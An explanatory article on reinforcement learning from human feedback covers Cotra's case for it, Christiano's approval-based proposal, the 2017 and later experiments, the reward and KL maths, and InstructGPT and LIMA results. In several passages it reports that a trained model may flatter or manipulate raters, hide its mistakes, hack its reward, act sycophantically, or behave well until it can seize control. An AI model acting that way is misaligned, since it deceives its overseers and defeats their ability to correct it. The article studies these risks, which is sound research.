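# Human feedback as a training signal for AI: why it was preferred to automated rewards, and its role as a foundation and baseline for alignment schemes

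## The three reasons for training AI on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by having people judge which of its outputs are better, then using a learning algorithm to push the system towards the kind they preferred. A joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that this could work with modern neural networks. Several people behind the method worked on it because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI, though many of them thought it would not be enough by itself to make a very capable system safe.

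In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that companies which trained ever more powerful models mainly on human ratings would, by default, end up with models that seize control from people. A reader soon pointed out that this kind of training looked a lot like what safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working on, and asked why they did it. Cotra gave three reasons in her reply, which is on her LessWrong comment page (*All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*). The alternatives to human feedback were even worse. Researchers needed it working before they could test more ambitious schemes. It also gave those schemes a realistic baseline, an ordinary method they would have to beat.

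### The terms

A training signal is the information a learning system receives during training about which of its outputs were better or worse. In reinforcement learning, this signal is a number called the reward. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as something that chooses outputs or actions. In a video game, it chooses a move based on what is on the screen, and in a chatbot, it chooses the next piece of text based on the conversation so far. The training algorithm gradually changes the policy to make choices that earned a high reward more likely.

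An automated reward is a reward that a computer calculates without a human or model judging the output. Examples include a game score, a proof checker's verdict, and the result of running tests on code. Language models get most of their training from another automated signal. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model reads existing documents and guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the signal is how much probability it gave to the token that came next. Engineers don't normally call this a reward, but Cotra grouped it with winning games and proving theorems, since nobody has to judge the output.

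With human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgments of what the model did, often through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict how a person would rate an output. In plain human feedback, people judge without help from AI systems, and nearly all the pessimism in Cotra's reply is about this version.

Any of these signals is open to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the signal without doing what it was meant to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent exploiting a bug in the program that simulates its environment. The paper proposes learning the reward from the user, so that the agent understands what the user intended. But a policy that learns from human ratings can still earn high ratings by flattering the rater or hiding its mistakes. Cotra's post lists both "telling humans what they want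 to hear" and manipulating people into overrating its work among the behaviors that would earn reward.

### What Cotra's reply claimed

Cotra's first reason compares human feedback with one particular use of automated rewards, which is to train a model on a whole collection of them (predict the text, win the games, prove the theorems) and wait for it to become smart enough to generalise to being helpful and following instructions. Nothing in such a collection rewards helpfulness directly, so the plan depends on the hope that the model will generalise this way. She also thought it seemed good to move the culture of AI labs away from easy, automated rewards and towards asking people. Her list of bad alternatives leaves out imitation, where the model learns to copy examples of good behaviour written by people. Christiano thought at around the same time that imitation worked nearly as well as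 RLHF for commercial purposes. Anyone who agrees with him will find her argument persuasive as a reason to prefer human feedback to game scores, but much less persuasive as a reason to prefer it to imitation, its closest rival.

The second reason was that, as Cotra put it, human feedback has to work "pretty well" before researchers can start testing later alignment strategies. She named debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge whose verdict is the reward; recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a more capable system; and training models so that people can understand their inner workings. Debate, for example, still requires turning a judge's opinion into a number and training a policy on it. If that step is unreliable, researchers can't learn much about debate from the experiment.

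Her remaining reason was that new alignment schemes need a baseline. To find out whether a scheme works better than human feedback, researchers need a decent version of human feedback to compare it with. Beating a model trained only to predict text would prove little, since nobody proposes to leave an assistant without further training.

Cotra wrote that many of the people who had these reasons, "certainly including Paul" Christiano, agreed with her post that pure human feedback was likely to lead to takeover. She also guessed that safety researchers shouldn't spend much more time refining it, and that most practitioners she had spoken to agreed. As examples of refining, she mentioned tricks for learning more from each human judgment, and further projects using un-enhanced RLHF to find out how it behaves. She gave OpenAI's work on models that write critiques as an example of a better direction,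 and called it a step towards debate. Elsewhere in the same discussions, though, she wrote that carefully constructed versions of debate and recursive reward modelling could make a significant difference, and put her probability of doom from AI at something like 25%.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano had argued for a version of this approach since 2015, when he was a doctoral student in learning theory at Berkeley. He thought the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people, perhaps assisted by AI systems, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to take highly rated actions. He contrasted this with trying to specify human values formally, or to define mathematically what it would mean for a machine to accept correction or to have little impact on the world.

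*Abstract approval-direction*, a page on Arbital, a wiki that hosted much early writing on AI alignment, summarises the proposal. The agent picks whichever action *a* has the highest V(*a*), a measure of how good its operator would judge that action to be after thinking it over. The rival design is an agent that maximises a utility function U, a formula that scores outcomes. If U is slightly wrong, that agent has a motive to hide the mistake and resist repair. By contrast, Christiano expected an agent with a slightly careless overseer to do slightly careless work, which the overseer would notice. He also liked that the designers could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthen the two together, without settling everything in advance.

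The overseer's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be as well as which action was best, as one of his examples shows. An agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that its overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and going round has an expected rating of 0.01, so the agent crosses, at a risk no sensible driver would accept. Finer ratings fix this. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0, and the long way round earns 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent goes round.

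Christiano saw two weaknesses from the start. An overseer may rate an action highly because he has misunderstood it, and the formula assumes that the machine can already predict what the overseer would say. Christiano considered several cases, from a machine that could answer that question in ordinary language to one that could only learn from labelled examples of approval and disapproval. He was less comfortable with the last case, which most resembles RLHF as people practise it.

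### From proposal to working method, 2015–2021

Another practical objection to human feedback was its cost. In image classification, people label a set of pictures once and any number of models can learn from it. Ratings of a model's own answers can't be reused in the same way, because answers differ between models and change as a model trains, so people have to keep rating for as long as training lasts. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a grant summary for Christiano's project on human oversight, describes meaningful human control as becoming "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves. Christiano's suggestions for reducing the cost included training an evaluator to predict the ratings, focusing human attention on the cases where it would teach the most, and mixing in cheaper kinds of data.

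By Christiano's account, before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had little interest in any deeper problems with the strategy. He joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered starting with synthetic feedback, generated by a program, to show that a practical amount would be enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that going straight to real people would be more convincing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour and claimed to have cut the cost of oversight enough for use on the best systems of the day. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford also tried the method on an older type of language model, but the prototype did not look promising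 enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined that year, planning to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and in 2018 he started a larger team that finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano had hoped for a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of something more ambitious by the end of that year, but later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe came to lead a separate group that applied it to products. Christiano's team also began work on simple settings where people needed AI help to solve parts of a task. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike succeeded him.

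Debate and related schemes took even longer. Christiano later said he had expected these schemes to produce interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

### Better, necessary, sufficient

People who argue about RLHF often conflate three claims: that human feedback is better than automated reward, that it is a necessary step towards something better, and that it is sufficient to make AI safe. Someone can believe any one of them without believing the other two.

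Cotra clearly claims in her reply that human feedback is better than automated rewards. That could be true even if both ways of training ended in disaster. Her point about baselines doesn't depend on this claim, since researchers need to measure a new scheme against whatever method developers would otherwise use, even if that method is bad.

The claim of necessity is there too, but in a limited form. Cotra said that researchers needed working human feedback in order to test a particular family of schemes, those that learn from a judge's verdict. She did not say that every route to safe AI runs through it. Christiano's reasoning explains why he thought the family worth the trouble: even if the simple version fails, he held, many of the proposed repairs have the same basic structure of learning from expensive evaluations. Whether to accept that depends on whether one thinks any repair of this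 kind can work. Christiano conceded that if the whole approach is impractical, the objection is a powerful one, because most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would then be unreal. (A separate complaint, that the work did harm by making AI more useful and so speeding it up, would stand even if he was right about the repairs.)

Nobody in this group claimed that plain human feedback is sufficient. Christiano expected simple versions to run into difficulties and thought they might be "totally unworkable". The consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well until it was strong enough to misbehave, then do damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was unsure whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes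 RLHF as "not a complete framework for developing safe AI", and separates faults that better methods could fix from limits that call for a different approach.

Part of the gap is that people who rate outputs see only what the system did, not what it was trying to do. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. A model that fits this definition can get the same ratings as one that behaves well because it expects to be rated, so training on those ratings doesn't directly favor the aligned model.

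Cotra's post identified an understandable reason for the confusion over whether human feedback is sufficient. She thought human feedback and obvious safety measures would probably solve the everyday problems that stop a company from selling a model, such as prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm, or an agent that deletes a codebase. A company could fix all of these, see its model behave well day to day, and be no safer from the takeover she described.

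## How human judgments become a reward

A game-playing agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could rate. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and used a reward model to score the rest.

Learning a reward from human judgments is meant for goals that people can recognise but can't easily program or demonstrate. To train a robot to scramble an egg with an automated reward, a programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition can lead to reward hacking. Demonstrations help with some tasks, but a person can't easily show a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body how to move.

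### The training loop

Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a person compares pairs of recorded clips of the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". The third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarding the "can't tell" answers. As the reward model changes, the policy learns to behave differently, which gives people new behaviour to compare.

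The loop never uses the game's own score. Because an agent can also pick up hints about its goal from its surroundings, the researchers blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also removed the rule that ended a robot's attempt when it fell over, since the agent would have learned from that alone that falling was bad.

The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent that way, especially on the robot tasks. In one test, a program instead gave the reward model the exact true reward for each clip. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robot tasks, even though an exact reward contains more information. The researchers thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which makes exact numbers hard to predict, and comparisons smooth out that variation. On the Atari games, neither approach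 was consistently better.

The length of the clips was a compromise. Raters needed some time to work out what was going on in even the shortest clip, and beyond that their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers picked the shortest length at which this proportion held. When they tried single frames on the robot tasks, they found they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

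People kept making comparisons throughout training because a reward model that has seen only early, clumsy behaviour learns only part of what matters. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of an untrained policy's behaviour, and people made the rest at a gradually falling rate as the policy improved. In a test where all the comparisons were collected at the start, the agent in Pong, a simple table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

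To make the human comparisons more useful, the researchers also trained three reward models on different samples of the data and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They admitted this method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### From a choice to a number

A comparison tells the system which clip a person liked, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The researchers got from one to the other with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each clip as having a hidden score and assumes that a person is more likely to pick the clip with the higher one:

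$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums of the rewards that the model predicts for each moment of clips A and B. Elo ratings in chess are based on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 2.0 and clip B a total reward of 1.0. Then $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1}$ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A.

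Training compares this prediction with what the person chose. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. Training adjusts the scores towards the person's choice, and the adjustment is stronger when the choice was unexpected. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has a size of 0.73 if the person chose B and 0.27 if they chose A.

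Only the difference between the scores affects the prediction, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons can therefore show that one clip is better than another, but not whether either is good in absolute terms. For this reason, the researchers rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them to train the policy.

The formula works poorly when the gap is large, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this lowers the chance of choosing A only slightly, from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%. The effect is larger at a gap of 10. The plain formula gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single slip by the rater produces a loss of 10, which can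 outweigh dozens of good answers. With the correction, the worse clip always has at least a 5% chance, and the same slip produces a loss of about 3.

### What the 2017 experiments found

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a reward function that the agent never saw, which the researchers used to measure its performance. They compared training on people's answers with training on the answers of a synthetic judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

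Most of the raters were contractors who had no knowledge of the algorithm. They took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to judge first by movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. For the games, they had to play for five minutes before rating anything. So the experiments tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that raters already understand, but could not show how good people's judgments would be on a task where they were unsure what to want.

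On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 answers from the synthetic judge nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 answers they did slightly better. Real people answered 700 questions per task. Their answers were usually only a little less useful than the synthetic judge's, ranging from half as useful to equally useful depending on the task.

The games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game. It approached that level more slowly on two other games. It improved a lot on Space Invaders and Breakout but never reached that level. With 5,500 answers per game from real people, the agent did about as well on most games as with the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse, and often about as well as with 40% fewer synthetic answers. On Qbert, the agent trained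 on human answers never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward in the driving game Enduro. A player scores by overtaking other cars, and an agent that starts by moving at random rarely manages it, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The synthetic judge hardly helped more, since its answers were based only on the true reward. But the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Giving credit for steps towards a goal, as well as for reaching it, is called reward shaping. Human feedback also worked significantly better than the synthetic judge's on Ant, a four-legged robot. The raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a handwritten bonus for staying upright, but it was less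 useful than the raters' preferences.

These wins are modest evidence that human feedback beats automated reward. Each result with real people came from a single training run, while the curves for the alternatives averaged three or five runs. On Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did about as well as DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the game's true reward. That reward already measured the goal correctly, and the raters gave the agent better hints about it.

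The better evidence comes from behaviours for which no reward function existed. With 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, the researchers trained Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With 800, they trained a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to run forwards on one leg. With about 1,300, they taught the Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. In these cases the researchers gave the feedback themselves and could judge success only by watching the result.

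The method cut the amount of human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated costs of about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

### The version for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method from games to text. The policy was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters. Contractors read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four possible continuations. Four options made better use of their time than two, because they had to read the opening only once. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a single number, so it started with everything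 the language model had learned. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe this as still a common way to build a reward model.

With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a passage in a more positive tone, and raters preferred it to the original model 88% of the time. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on the output of a program trained to recognise positive product reviews. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and produced what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", models that mostly lifted whole sentences from the article. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They also warned that when the same people train and evaluate a model, the evaluation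 can't show whether their judgments capture what anyone cares about.

Judging text was also less clear-cut than judging whether a robot had fallen over. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the contractors 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Some of that disagreement was unavoidable, because the options were often very similar.

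Continuing to collect comparisons during training helped on some tasks but not others. It made no real difference for tone. For the Reddit summaries, raters 71% of the time preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons over one trained only on comparisons collected at the start, and the second model often wrote inaccurate summaries.

Later projects settled on the three stages that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, its 2022 model for following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues explain that developers don't stop after imitation because good answers are expensive to write, and because qualities such as tone or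 politeness rarely have one correct answer to copy. Choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

The final stage maximises this objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s answer to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many prompts and over the answers the policy might give. Without the rest of the formula, training would only push the policy toward the highest score.

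The rest is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those the reference model would give, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the divergence, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier each of the policy's answers is under the policy than under the reference model, then averages over the answers.

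For example, suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer loses 0.3, so a score of 1.5 becomes 1.2. Another answer that scores 1.3 and is equally likely under both models keeps its 1.3 and now ranks higher.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three reasons. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores may mean little for other text. In the tone experiments, where raters judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers let the policy drift further, its reward rose but its text became less natural. Runs with the same $\beta$ could drift by quite different amounts, so the researchers sometimes set a target for the drift instead of fixing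 $\beta$, and had the program raise or lower $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach it.

There is an exact formula for the policy that this objective favours most. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of Nathan Lambert's 2026 course on training language models, derives it:

$$\pi_{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to give two answers, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.0. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, which is also how often the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a person would choose it. If $\beta$ is 10, the penalty dominates and the figure falls to 52%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy gives the better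 answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. This formula is also the starting point for direct preference optimization, a popular method from 2023 that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### How far current training follows this recipe

The order of the stages has stayed the same. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant method for reasoning models since the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. But developers now take the reward from several sources, and many have dropped the drift penalty.

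*GLM-5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5 model in stages. After supervised fine-tuning, Z.ai used reinforcement learning on maths, science and code, where automatic judges marked each answer right or wrong, and then on longer tasks with checkable results, such as software repairs and web searches. A general stage followed, aimed at accuracy, empathy and style. Its reward combined fixed rules, reward models that score a finished answer, and language models that write an evaluation. The paper reports that the scoring models gave steadier signals than the evaluating models but were easier for the policy to exploit. Z.ai also mixed in answers written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tended to become wordy and formulaic.

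*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) went further. It kept rules and test cases for work that a program can check, but for everything else it dropped the conventional reward model, which is trained on large numbers of human labels. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The paper reports that this needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

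Lambert says the drift penalty is falling out of use, especially for models that use tools. GLM-5's engineers removed it to speed up learning, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trains its recent Kimi models without one. In TMax, a recipe for training command-line agents, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert attributes the wider change to policies having much less room to exploit a reward that a program verifies than one that a reward model predicts. Engineers of tool-using models now worry more about small mismatches between the software that generates the model's answers and the software that trains on them.

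The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, once used to keep a model near its starting point, is now used to merge the skills of several models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then trained a single model to stay close to them by this measure.

Where developers still collect human comparisons, the process looks much like it did in 2019. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes raters choosing on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers often reduce to a choice between A and B before fitting the reward model. The data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so suppliers deliver it in weekly batches while the developers retrain. The price has changed a lot since 2019, and a contract worth about $500,000 now counts as small. The balance between human and AI preference data in training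 the newest models is not public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

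## Why next-token prediction was not thought enough

Nearly everything a language model knows comes from pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced InstructGPT, reported that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into pretraining. It described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had. If so, better next-token prediction and a well-written prompt might have been enough without fine-tuning.

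The argument that they would not be enough goes like this:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever text came next in a document, good or bad.
2. People who ask an assistant for something want a helpful and truthful answer.
3. The likeliest continuation of a request is often something else.
4. A better predictor is better at finding the likeliest continuation, and that alone doesn't make the continuation the answer people wanted.

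Few people dispute what next-token prediction rewards or what users want, but they disagree about how much the two differ and whether something cheaper than human feedback can close the gap.

OpenAI illustrated the gap between predicting text and following instructions with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. GPT-3's output was a poor answer but a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily have come from a list of exercises. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike explained that GPT-3 was guessing the pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

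Prediction also falls short when the format is clear, as in summarisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that prediction training doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose, to invent an example, that the next word in a person's summary is "large", and the model has split its probability evenly between "large", "big", "huge" and "sizeable". Its loss is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. The loss is the same if the next word is "Tuesday" and the model has split its probability evenly between four days of the week, even though any of the four adjectives would have done and three of the four days are false. Prediction training also pushes the model to give probability to every human example, including the careless ones. And when the model generates text, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which may be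 unlike anything in its training data.

Scale fixes some mistakes, such as errors about what happened on Tuesday. It does much less for the Moon prompt, because a larger model still predicts webpage text, only more accurately. Scale may even make some problems worse. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, 2023) found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, a behavior known as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same trend. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), though, the trend depends on the setting, and differences in model family, preference data and test design may account for some of it.

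### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had included short summaries to test prediction against human feedback. They fine-tuned models to predict those summaries, then trained some of the models further on about 65,000 human comparisons, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. People then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own.

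People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to predict the posters' summaries. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training at 6.7 billion parameters. Even with length controlled for, people preferred the feedback-trained 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

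The researchers also compared human feedback with ROUGE, a standard automated score for summaries. ROUGE counts how many words and short phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person, so a summary can score well while reversing who did what. If the reference were "the dog bit the postman", then "the postman bit the dog" would contain all the same words and three of the same four word pairs. The reward models detected this kind of error. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in the reference summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

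ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, and about 50% on summaries from the feedback-trained model, which is no better than tossing a coin. To see what happened under optimisation, the researchers generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number to choose from, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. (Strong optimisation against a reward model eventually made summaries worse too.)

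The most direct test of prediction in "Learning to summarize from human feedback" used the supervised models' own probabilities. If learning to predict text were enough to learn what makes a good summary, these models should give the better of two summaries a higher probability. On pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, the probabilities agreed with raters no more than 50% of the time, compared with 62% for the reward models. Larger supervised models didn't reliably agree with raters more often.

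Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the researchers said they were unable to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries for the supervised models to copy. This left a big gap in the study, because it showed only that human feedback beats imitating Reddit posters, a much weaker baseline than imitating good writers.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) included a baseline trained on good examples. About 40 contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 training prompts, some of which they had written themselves and others that customers had sent to OpenAI. They also ranked four to nine model answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers to produce the baseline, then trained it further against a reward model fitted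 to the rankings.

Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text to get plain GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the opening with the higher reward-model score became the prompted baseline. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions.

| Opponent (each with 175 billion parameters) | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
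|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the best opening text | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the 71% and 73% are too close to tell apart. In the researchers' overall ranking, InstructGPT came first, followed by the model fine-tuned on contractors' answers, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3.

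Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which was trained on human judgments to follow instructions, over the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the best evidence that scale doesn't close the gap. The results on truthfulness were more mixed. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, most versions of InstructGPT showed a small but significant improvement, though the smallest did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

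The test prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the researchers got similar results with prompts that people had sent to GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. However, the preference scores only measure what contractors liked, and InstructGPT still accepted false premises and hedged on easy questions.

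Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on some academic tests. The researchers reversed most of the drop by mixing some next-token prediction back into the training. So prediction remained useful even in the experiment that did most to establish human feedback.

### Imitating good examples

In early 2023 Christiano, one of the researchers behind both studies, defended his view that imitation was commercially almost as good as RLHF. He pointed to two OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and had added RLHF for text-davinci-003. Comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference between them. He also thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations.

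One objection to comparing average quality was that supervised fine-tuning might match RLHF on typical answers but be worse at preventing bad ones, which matter a lot to a company releasing a product. Critics cited Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Some guessed that Microsoft had tuned it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly, and nobody in the discussion had the information to settle it.

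Even text-davinci-002 wasn't trained by pure imitation. Its fine-tuning data seems to have consisted of model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so their judgments shaped the model through the choice of examples.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the strongest case for imitation in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning or reward model. When people compared answers to 300 prompts, they judged the fine-tuned model's answer as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, Google's Bard's 58%, and GPT-4's 43%. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which style to use with users, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis.

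These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people strictly preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The models had also started from different pretrained models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledged that the prompt writers had been in contact with the people who wrote the training examples. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. That fits the worry about rare bad answers, although only 13 of LIMA's training examples dealt with safety.

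LIMA also gives some support to the argument that next-token prediction was not enough. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they had to choose by hand when to stop training, using a separate set of 50 prompts. Human judgment of quality also entered through the choice of data, since 400 of the 1,000 training examples used top answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, each with a score of at least 10 from users' votes.

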